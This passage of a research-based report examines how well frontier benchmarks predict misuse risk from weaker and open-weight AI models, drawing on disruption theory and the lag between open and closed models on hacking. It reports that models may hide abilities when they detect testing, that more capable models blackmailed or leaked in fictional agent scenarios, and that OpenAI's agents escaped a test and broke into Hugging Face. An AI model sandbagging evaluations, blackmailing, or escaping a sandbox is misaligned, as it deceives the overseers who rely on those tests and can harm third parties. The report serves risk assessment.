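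The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the extra training to 0.76 after it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. In the ranking they plot for question answering, Qwen1.5-14B started around 50th, just below a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters. It rose to around 14th after training, so its low initial rank had little to do with what it could learn to do.

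This is a problem for the third condition and a reason to fine-tune an open model before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also makes the original scores unreliable for judging which of two small models has more potential, even when neither scores close to the floor.

But another of Zhang and colleagues' findings supports using general capability to predict risk. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Among models without instruction training, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning also tended to score higher afterwards. A model that is weak by this measure will probably remain weaker than its rivals after they all get the same training. An evaluator could use this measure to check a surprisingly low score.

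The experiment is limited as evidence about danger. All the benchmarks tested ordinary skills, and each came with at least 1,000 training examples, which an attacker may not have for a rare laboratory technique. The researchers also kept only two of the nine benchmarks that require models to write out their answers, partly because such tests were too hard for small models like GPT-2 (a floor effect).

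### How safety scores vary with capability

If every risk rose and fell with general capability, a low capability score would be enough to show low risk. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it became its capability score. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the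 Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 100% when the order is the same and −100% when it is reversed.

| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | More accurate judgements about everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Less difference in decisions about different groups | 33.2% |
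| Human-written jailbreaks | Fewer successful attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge that could be useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely captured general capability. The direction of the correlation with capability also matters, not just its size. The WMDP results strongly support frontier testing, because weaker models consistently had less dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Weaker models were also less sycophantic. They did worse on TruthfulQA, however, so a low capability score would predict more false answers and a greater risk of harm to people who rely on those answers.

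Capability was a poor predictor of how models ranked on jailbreaks and discrimination. It accounted for about 77% of the variation in rankings on WMDP's biosecurity questions but only about 10% on human-written jailbreaks, where each share is the square of the correlation. With 26 models, a correlation of 30% in either direction could also easily arise by chance.

Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. Nearly all of them are low-end by current standards, so the results are more relevant to weak models than to the latest frontier systems, although developers have changed their safety training methods since then.

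Later work broadly supports the mixed picture. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The paper's main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

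Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones were exceptions. Desai and colleagues used the simplest item response model to test whether one underlying trait could predict an AI model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits could. Separate traits improved the predictions very little for pairs of capability benchmarks, but about five times as much for a benchmark of refusal paired with one of excessive refusal. A capability score cannot replace a measurement of either kind of refusal.

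They also found that a test's format can affect how models rank more than its subject does. Benchmarks that used the same scoring method tended to rank models similarly even when they measured different things. Poor reasoning can also give a weak model a bad safety score. For example, in one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly.

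Incompetence can also make a model look safe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, gives an agent credit for safety if it tries to do harm and fails. They ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the results with a combined score from the general exams MMLU and GPQA. Two weak models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, had similar GPQA scores but got AgentHarm safety scores of 0.89 and 0.35.

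Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between exam scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. Exam scores had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. But the second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the comparison to 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks also disappeared when the number of models increased from seven to 18. Small comparisons like these are too unstable to support a general rule about whether weak models behave better or worse than strong ones.

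### What a pass rate leaves out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on a binary measure, the percentage of answers judged safe or unsafe. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. About four-fifths of the benchmarks tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance.

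A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people attempt each kind of harm, so similar refusal rates can imply quite different amounts of harmful output. As a partial correction, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm requests and 95.1% of its requests for hateful content. After the correction, the estimated rates were about one unsafe answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hateful content.

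For low-end models, the correction would need data on how people use them. The estimates for Haiku relied on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. People may ask different things of a small model running on their own computer, where nobody else sees the conversation.

A single pass rate can also hide inconsistent behaviour. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 bias and safety questions three times under each of several conditions. Depending on the condition, the answers differed between runs for up to 21% of the questions. Someone who wants harmful help can ask again, so one refusal in a test may not mean the model would keep refusing.

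### When benchmarks overstate the risk

The true risk can be lower than a frontier benchmark score suggests, although people who object that these tests omit something usually assume it is higher. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS describes. Language models were by then outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the trial tested whether they would help beginners do real experiments.

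The participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. They gave the participants goals but no protocols. The main measure was how many participants completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

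Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so the trial found no significant uplift on its main measure. The participants' conversations show some of the reasons. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

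The trial also had a floor effect. So few people finished in either group that a moderate benefit would have been hard to detect. Finer measures were more favourable to AI, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit for novices, but it can't rule out a modest one.

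A clearly weaker model would presumably have helped these participants no more than the models in the trial did. Benchmark scores probably overstated the danger of beginners using the best models of mid-2025 to make a virus, and there is even less reason to worry about a low-end model with a lower score. Hong and colleagues didn't test experienced biologists or later models, which might help users more. The gap they found also comes largely from the difficulty of physical work, which a beginner doesn't have to do when the harmful product is text, such as a scam message.

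### Awareness of being tested

The fourth condition for ruling out a harm is that the model tried to succeed, and this may be easier to meet with small models. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might hide an ability during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined how this awareness varies across 15 open models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

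The researchers gave each model prompts that resembled either tests or ordinary use and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They took the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt and checked how well it sorted another 400 prompts into the same two categories. This method worked better in larger models, and the improvement roughly followed a power law in the number of parameters.

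This is moderately good news for tests of small models, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured whether they could distinguish tests from ordinary use by looking inside a model, but did not check whether the model behaved differently as a result. They also reported results for each model's best-performing layer, and larger models generally have more layers to choose from, which could account for a little of the trend.

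The trend wasn't universal either. Gemma 3 27B didn't fit its family's pattern, and the main analysis excluded Alibaba's Qwen models because their awareness of being tested did not rise with size. This is a sizable exception, since Qwen models are among the most popular open models. Even a model with no such awareness can fail because it misunderstood the required format, and evaluators can check for this by reading its answers.

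## Disruption theory and its application to AI risk

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed disruption theory in the 1990s to explain how successful companies lose their markets to products that are worse by the usual measures. He argued that a company can misjudge a rival product by scoring it only on the qualities the company's best customers care about. Evaluators who score every AI model on frontier tests might make a similar mistake. But the theory is about sales rather than harm, and researchers disagree about how well it applies even to business.

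### Sustaining and disruptive innovation

In *Disruptive Technologies*, Bower and Christensen (1995) asked why leading companies often fail to stay at the top of their industries when technologies or markets change. They traced this partly to customers, who "wield extraordinary power in directing a company's investments". Christensen set out the theory at length in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*.

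In Christensen's terms, a sustaining innovation improves a product in ways that an established company's customers already value. It can be as small as a fifth blade on a razor or as large as a major breakthrough. A disruptive innovation is worse in those respects at first, but cheaper, smaller or more convenient, and it appeals to people at the edge of the market. Christensen called the established companies incumbents and the newcomers entrants.

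Christensen's main evidence came from disk drives, which buyers had long judged by capacity and recording density. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) explain in *Disruptive Innovation* that incumbents usually led when a new technology improved those measures. When new drives were small, light and rugged but no better by the usual measures, new companies led their development, while incumbents languished or failed. This pattern recurred over several generations of the technology.

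A ranking of drives by capacity would have accurately put the small ones at the bottom, but it wouldn't have shown a manager how useful a small drive would be to someone building a small computer.

Incumbents leave room for such products by overshooting, or improving a product beyond what some of its customers can use. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, describe two footholds for entrants. A low-end foothold consists of existing customers who would accept a plainer product for less money, such as the shoppers who moved to discount stores. A new-market foothold consists of people who had gone without the product. Xerox, for example, made expensive photocopiers for large corporations, while school librarians and bowling-league organisers made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other companies began selling these customers personal copiers, and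 gradually built a major position in the market that Xerox valued.

Christensen and his co-authors write that the original theory covered only low-end disruption and that they added new-market disruption later. But the analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, classes the original disk-drive account as new-market disruption.

Incumbents usually have good reasons to ignore an entrant. *Foundations for Growth*, an article by Christensen and two co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes "asymmetries of motivation": a company earns attractive margins by selling better products to demanding customers, and much less by selling to people already satisfied with existing products. An entrant with no other customers may be glad of the smaller profit. Interviews with disk-drive managers showed that their companies' budgeting procedures favoured large markets with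 familiar customers and left little money for the alternatives, even when senior managers wanted to change course.

Asking customers doesn't necessarily help. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Disruption Opportunity* recounts how the chief executive of a leading disk-drive company dismissed reports about a new product because a survey showed that none of his customers were buying it. The survey may well have been accurate, but other people were buying the product.

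Once the incumbents have given up the bottom of the market, the entrants there compete with one another on price. The survivors improve their products and move upmarket, where margins are better. How long this takes depends on how quickly the underlying technology improves. According to Christensen and colleagues, the steelmaker Nucor took more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional producers, while the computer maker Compaq caught up with the industry leader, DEC, in 12 years.

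The theory therefore doesn't cover every cheap or successful newcomer. Christensen and his co-authors argue that Uber didn't disrupt the taxi business, because it started in San Francisco, a city with plenty of taxis, and offered existing taxi riders a service that many considered better. Tesla doesn't fit the theory either, because it started with expensive cars, a market that established carmakers cared about, and they responded by investing heavily.

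### Good enough while still far behind

The arithmetic of overshoot is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose an incumbent's product starts at 80 units of performance and an entrant's at 10, and both double every year. A typical customer needs 40 units at the start, and that need grows by 20% a year. The entrant meets the need after $t$ years, where

$$10 \times 2^t = 40 \times 1.2^t, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln (2/1.2)} \approx 2.7$$

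| Year | Incumbent | Entrant | Customer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 160 | 20 | 48 |
| 2 | 320 | 40 | 58 |
| 3 | 640 | 80 | 69 |

The incumbent's product is eight times as good as the entrant's in every row. Anyone who tracked only this ratio would have seen no change in three years, even though the entrant's product became adequate for this customer in that time.

The result depends heavily on the size and growth of the customer's need. If the need stayed at 40, the entrant would reach it in exactly two years. If it grew by 60% a year, the entrant would take about 6.2 years, and if it doubled every year, as the products do, the entrant would never reach it. A customer who needed 10,000 units at the start, growing by 20% a year, would have to wait about 9.5 years for the incumbent's product to be good enough and about 13.5 years for the entrant's.

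### How well the theory fits business history

The historian Jill Lepore published the best-known attack on the theory in *The New Yorker* in 2014. Slate (2014) considered her rereading of Christensen's cases the strongest part of the article. Christensen had cited disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel as industries where disruptive products brought down profitable incumbents, and Lepore found facts in each that didn't fit his account.

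Christensen used Seagate as an example of a disk-drive company that moved too slowly to the smaller 3.5-inch format. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* quotes Lepore's finding that Seagate's sales doubled between 1989 and 1990, to $2.4 billion. Seagate was the largest company in the industry in 1997, the year Christensen's book came out.

Lepore also pointed out that US Steel, supposedly a victim of small, cheap mills, was still the country's largest steelmaker, and she blamed its troubles on strikes. In an interview quoted in Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*, Christensen replied that competitors had driven the company out of everything except high-end sheet steel, and that disruption is "a process, not an event". This is a reasonable answer about US Steel if he was right about its products. But treating disruption as a process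 also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a thriving incumbent is in the early stages of decline.

King and Baatartogtokh checked the theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They examined whether each of 77 cases from two of Christensen's books contained four elements of the theory. They consulted at least one expert on each case and did not mention disruption until the end of the discussion.

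| Element of the theory | Cases in which the experts doubted or rejected it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| Incumbents overshot what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases (9%) had all four. Lack of overshoot was the main obstacle. Customers of local computer networks kept finding uses for faster connections, and a medical expert wondered whether overshoot in surgery would mean "too little risk of death". Computer animation replaced hand drawing because hand drawing cost too much, not because its quality exceeded what audiences wanted.

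The experts may have misjudged some cases, and in many cases the verdict depends on what counts as a need. But Christensen and his co-author chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so it should have done well on them. Christensen had answered earlier statistical criticism by arguing that the measures were too crude and that close study of individual cases supported him. King and Baatartogtokh tried to address that objection with their interviews.

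The theory also has a mixed record of prediction. In the 1990s Christensen and Bower expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace larger ones. When a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they had warned about. By 2015 larger drives still dominated and nobody made 1.8-inch ones. Christensen and Raynor predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace radiation imaging, but other scanning technologies improved so quickly that ultrasound remained a specialised tool for uses such as prenatal care.

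Christensen and his co-authors accept that the theory has changed. They treat failed disruptions as showing the theory's limits, and in 2015 they claimed that using it still measurably improves predictions about new businesses. Their 2018 article also describes incumbents that survived by setting up separate units to pursue the new product.

Disruption theory defines a product as disruptive only relative to particular businesses. Christensen argued, for example, that the internet was a sustaining innovation for discount brokers, whose business it suited, but a disruptive one for full-service brokers. It may therefore be hard to tell in advance whom a product will disrupt.

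### Disruption among AI companies

Writers applying the theory to AI have treated different companies as the incumbents. Gautam Mukunda, whom Christensen mentored, gives that role to OpenAI and Anthropic in a 2026 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. He argues that they pay for research staff and data centres to serve demanding users, while a company selling last year's level of capability can avoid most of those costs and charge much less.

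By contrast, Ojomo (2025), who works at a research institute named after Christensen, compares ChatGPT and Gemini to early transistor radios in *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*. Those radios sounded worse than radios with vacuum tubes but were portable and cheap enough for teenagers. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2025), similarly suggests that asking whether a language model can retrieve information precisely may be like asking whether an Apple II, an early home computer, could match the uptime of a mainframe.

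Mukunda considers the objection that there may be no limit to how much intelligence people can use, in which case frontier models would never overshoot their needs. He replies that the theory only requires the best models to exceed the needs of most of the market. As evidence, he cites the users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older model whose warmth they preferred to the greater ability of GPT-5.

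By his own figures, though, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 800,000 people, were still choosing GPT-4o each day. They also preferred the old model for its manner, so their protest is better evidence that capability scores omit something people want than that GPT-5 was more capable than they needed.

Purchasing decisions are more relevant. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini that found nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to increase their use of cheaper open-weight models over the following year. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and reported a 90% fall in coding costs. The German software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open ones, including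 in an assistant for its own consultants.

This is fairly good evidence that open models are now adequate for some professional work. It is weaker evidence of a general shift, because the survey recorded plans rather than actual use, and the other two examples are single companies, one of them reporting its own savings. It also does not show that businesses are adopting low-end models, since the open models Revolut's engineers find good enough may be quite close to the frontier.

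### From customers to harms

Mukunda and Ojomo write about competition and work, not about dangerous uses of AI. Extending disruption theory to AI risk is an analogy. It combines Christensen's account of markets with separate evidence about how evaluators test models.

| In a market | In the misuse of AI |
|---|---|
| The performance a customer needs | The capability a harm requires |
| The incumbents' usual measure of quality | The frontier benchmark |
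| Qualities the measure leaves out | Price, privacy, freedom to modify the model, freedom from monitoring |
| Customers the incumbents overlook | People who can't get harmful help from a frontier model |

The capability a harm requires corresponds to the need in the overshoot example. If a small model can already write a convincing scam message, a scammer may gain little from a model that can also prove theorems. The small model's distance from the frontier is then a poor guide to whether it can help him. In the earlier product for expected harm, the chance $c$ that the model can supply the missing step is already high.

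The capability needed to cause harm may rise over time. The chemistry of a poison doesn't change, but banks improve their fraud checks and software companies fix vulnerabilities. Where defenders raise the required capability as fast as low-end models improve, those models will still fall short, like the entrant whose customers' needs doubled every year.

The overlooked qualities mostly affect two other factors in the product, the number of attempts and the chance that the safeguards fail. A capability benchmark measures neither, much as a drive's storage capacity didn't measure how well it would fit inside a small computer.

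Defenders value some of the same qualities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. Cybernews cites Philip Rathle, an executive at the database company Neo4j, as saying that Hugging Face used open models in its defence because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough.

Christensen's distinction between low-end and new-market footholds helps in thinking about marginal risk. A fraudster who switches from a paid chatbot to a free open model is like a customer at the low end of an existing market. He already had help, so the open model mainly saves him money. Someone whom a company has banned, or who is afraid of leaving a record, is more like a customer in a new market, such as the librarian with carbon paper. That person's alternative is a search engine or no help at all, so a mediocre open model might add a good deal. The same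 model can therefore give two people very different amounts of uplift for the same crime.

The theory's account of motivation also applies to AI evaluators. Their time is limited, and the newest frontier model is usually the most likely to reach a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking first, so it makes sense to test it first, just as it made sense for disk-drive companies to build what their best customers wanted. AI companies' rules that call for new tests mainly when capability rises have a similar effect to the disk-drive companies' budgeting procedures, because a weaker model can go untested without anyone deciding to ignore it.

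### Limits of the analogy

A business needs enough customers to survive, but one person may be enough to cause harm. An open model with a tiny market share could therefore add risk if its users included a capable attacker, while a model that won most of the market might add none. Evidence that businesses are switching to open models is not evidence that misuse is rising, but it does suggest that developers will have money and reasons to keep improving these models, which criminals can then use without having paid for the improvements.

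For the same reason, only some criticisms of the theory weaken the analogy. Seagate's survival and the 29 incumbents that didn't flounder don't weaken it, because a fraud victim is harmed whether or not OpenAI later loses its business to a cheaper rival. King and Baatartogtokh's finding about overshoot matters much more. If real products rarely exceed what customers can use, frontier models may rarely exceed what criminals can use, and a better model would nearly always make a crime easier. A scammer who chose a weak model would then give up fluency or patience that could have made the scam more profitable.

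Their animation example partly rescues the analogy. People will accept an inferior product that does the job if they save enough, even if they would have preferred the better one. A criminal might give up some quality in return for privacy. The analogy then doesn't require overshoot, but capability still matters, and how much quality people will give up is an empirical question.

Frontier developers also behave differently from the theory's incumbents, who retreat from the bottom of the market. Google sells Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic sells Claude Haiku, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, so the leading companies have not overlooked cheap models. Their cheap closed models come with monitoring and account bans, which makes them a poor choice for someone who wants to avoid both. The analogy with disruption theory therefore works better for open weights than for low prices.

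Disruption theory works less well for the strongest open models. By Christensen's definition, a large and fairly expensive model such as Kimi K3 looks more like Tesla than like a cheap steel mill. The theory predicts that incumbents will take such an entrant seriously, and evaluators do seem to notice strong open models, as SaferAI did with GLM-5.2. The risks of a strong open model come from high capability combined with open weights, and frontier tests can detect the capability.

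Some harms may also require more capability than any current low-end model has. The laboratory trial described earlier suggests that even frontier models had not overshot what novices needed to make a virus, and a much weaker model would have fallen further short. Those novices are comparable to the customer who needed 10,000 units. The required capability should not be treated as a single number, however, because the models in the trial helped more with some steps than with others.

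A frontier benchmark can show whether a model is capable enough to cause a particular harm, as well as which model is ahead. The table above covers only the second use. A developer that clears a new model because it scores below an existing one is relying on that ranking, and could miss a weak model that has become good enough to cause harm. But frontier safety policies set thresholds for particular harms, and a threshold is an estimate of how much capability the harm requires. An evaluator who tested every small model against the threshold would see when one reached it, however far ahead the frontier had moved. Disruption theory therefore gives little reason to distrust a well-designed biology threshold. It raises more doubt about comparisons between models, and about harms, such as fraud, for which most developers have set no threshold.

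### Predictions to check against evidence

The 1.8-inch drive is a reminder that a plausible story about a small, cheap product can be wrong. If the analogy holds, several things should be true of AI models, and evidence could contradict each of them:

1. Low-end models should pass fixed tests that earlier low-end models failed, even if their distance from the frontier stays the same. Evaluators can check this by giving successive small models the same questions. The prediction fails if small models stop improving. Where defenders keep raising the required capability, a fixed test would have to become harder as well.
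2. Harms that require little capability should become feasible with low-end models well before demanding ones do. If small models are as useless for fraud as they are for virology, a general capability score is a better guide to risk than the analogy implies.
3. Some people who misuse AI should choose a weaker model because it is cheap, private or free of safeguards. If nearly all of them use the strongest model they can get, and find ways around its refusals, the overlooked qualities matter less.
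4. Models with the same capability score should differ in how much harmful help people actually get from them, depending on safeguards and on whether the weights are open.

The third prediction will be the hardest to test. Companies can look for and report misuse on their own services, but nobody sees what people ask a model running on their own computer. Published cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if many offenders have moved to open ones.

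## How soon open models reach frontier capabilities

A low-end model can become capable enough to cause harm even if it remains just as far behind the frontier. Frontier tests may still provide warning of this, because a closed model has usually reached the same level first. If open models match the frontier's capabilities some months later, evaluators can test the leading models thoroughly, record when each dangerous ability appears, and predict roughly when anyone will be able to download a model that has it. Separate tests of weaker models would then add little information.

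This early-warning argument has three premises:

1. The lag between closed and open models is stable enough to plan around.
2. Open models gain abilities in the same order as closed models did.
3. Governments, companies and other defenders make use of the time.

Most of the good evidence concerns hacking, because evaluators have given open and closed models the same hacking tasks.

### AISI's comparison of hacking ability

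The most detailed comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June. Both looked like candidates for the strongest open model in cyber operations when they came out.

AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The hardest eight usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

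The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker with initial access must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

From these results, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

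The open models were also much cheaper to use than the closed models they matched:

| Closed model and comparable open model | Cost per task that both always solved | Cost of one full run on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 | $85 and $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 | $85 and $1.19 |

V4-Pro therefore cost about 1/45 as much per task as Opus 4.5. The comparison includes only tasks that both models always completed, so the saving may be smaller on harder work. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other hosts, which may charge different amounts.

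The study has several other limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has fewer networks than narrow tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

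The lag's most important limit for early warning is that it measures only how old closed models are when open models match them. Defenders need to know how long today's frontier models will stay ahead, which nobody can measure until an open model catches up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI says its figures can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

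### How stable the lag is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compared their general ability using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and counted the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better.

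This method is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. By raw score, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The gap then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared, a change that a single average doesn't show.

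A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, using mostly Epoch data, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. The analysts divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open models took to reach each level after the first closed model did. They counted the full delay without allowing for near misses, so part of the difference from Epoch's four months comes from the method.

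The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably due more to training. Some developers of open models may train on public test questions or keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise. Epoch accepts that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that its own estimate may therefore be too low. But the private figure may also be too high. To keep the questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for open models, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Some closed-model companies have also had better access to a few of the private tests.

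The private figure is probably the better guide to general practical ability, because an attacker's problem is unlikely to resemble a public exam question. For hacking, direct tests such as AISI's are better than either figure.

The lag between closed and open models has changed over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and found that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but didn't fully match it.

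Researchers disagree on whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months, for the period from 2023 to October 2025, to four months in a later estimate. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since R1 came out in January 2025.

Other estimates from 2026 fall within the same broad range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch index of hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research, in a study reported by The Decoder, measured hacking ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

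| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 on hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

A planner could reasonably expect the best open model to be three to ten months behind the frontier, but would have little basis for choosing a number within that range.

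The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every $d$ months and open models are $L$ months behind, closed models can complete tasks $2^{L/d}$ times as long. Lyptus found that the doubling time since 2024 was 5.7 months, the same as the lag, so closed models could handle hacking tasks about twice as long as open models. If the doubling time fell to four months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.7. Open models would still be improving faster than before, and defenders would have no more time to prepare for any given ability.

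### Models that run on a home computer

The leading open models are much too large for most people to run, so defenders should have more warning before a capability reaches low-end models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with a top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run a model that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate covered models with up to about 40 billion parameters and used four general measures of ability.

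Epoch's estimate is now more than a year old, and Epoch cautioned that the practical lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks. A model small enough for a phone would presumably lag further. On this evidence, frontier tests give at least several months' warning about what people can run at home, and perhaps more than a year for the smallest models.

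The warning time is shorter when users don't need to own the hardware. They can rent computers to run a large open model or pay a company that hosts one, and AISI's prices show that this can be very cheap.

### Whether abilities arrive in the same order

A single lag figure is only useful if open models resemble older closed models on every kind of task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not. It matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short, narrow tasks, which put it about five months behind. But in a long attack on the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier for hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that test.

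AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled on the network because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. The cause affects the forecast because better software around the model might fix poor planning sooner than it could make up for a missing skill.

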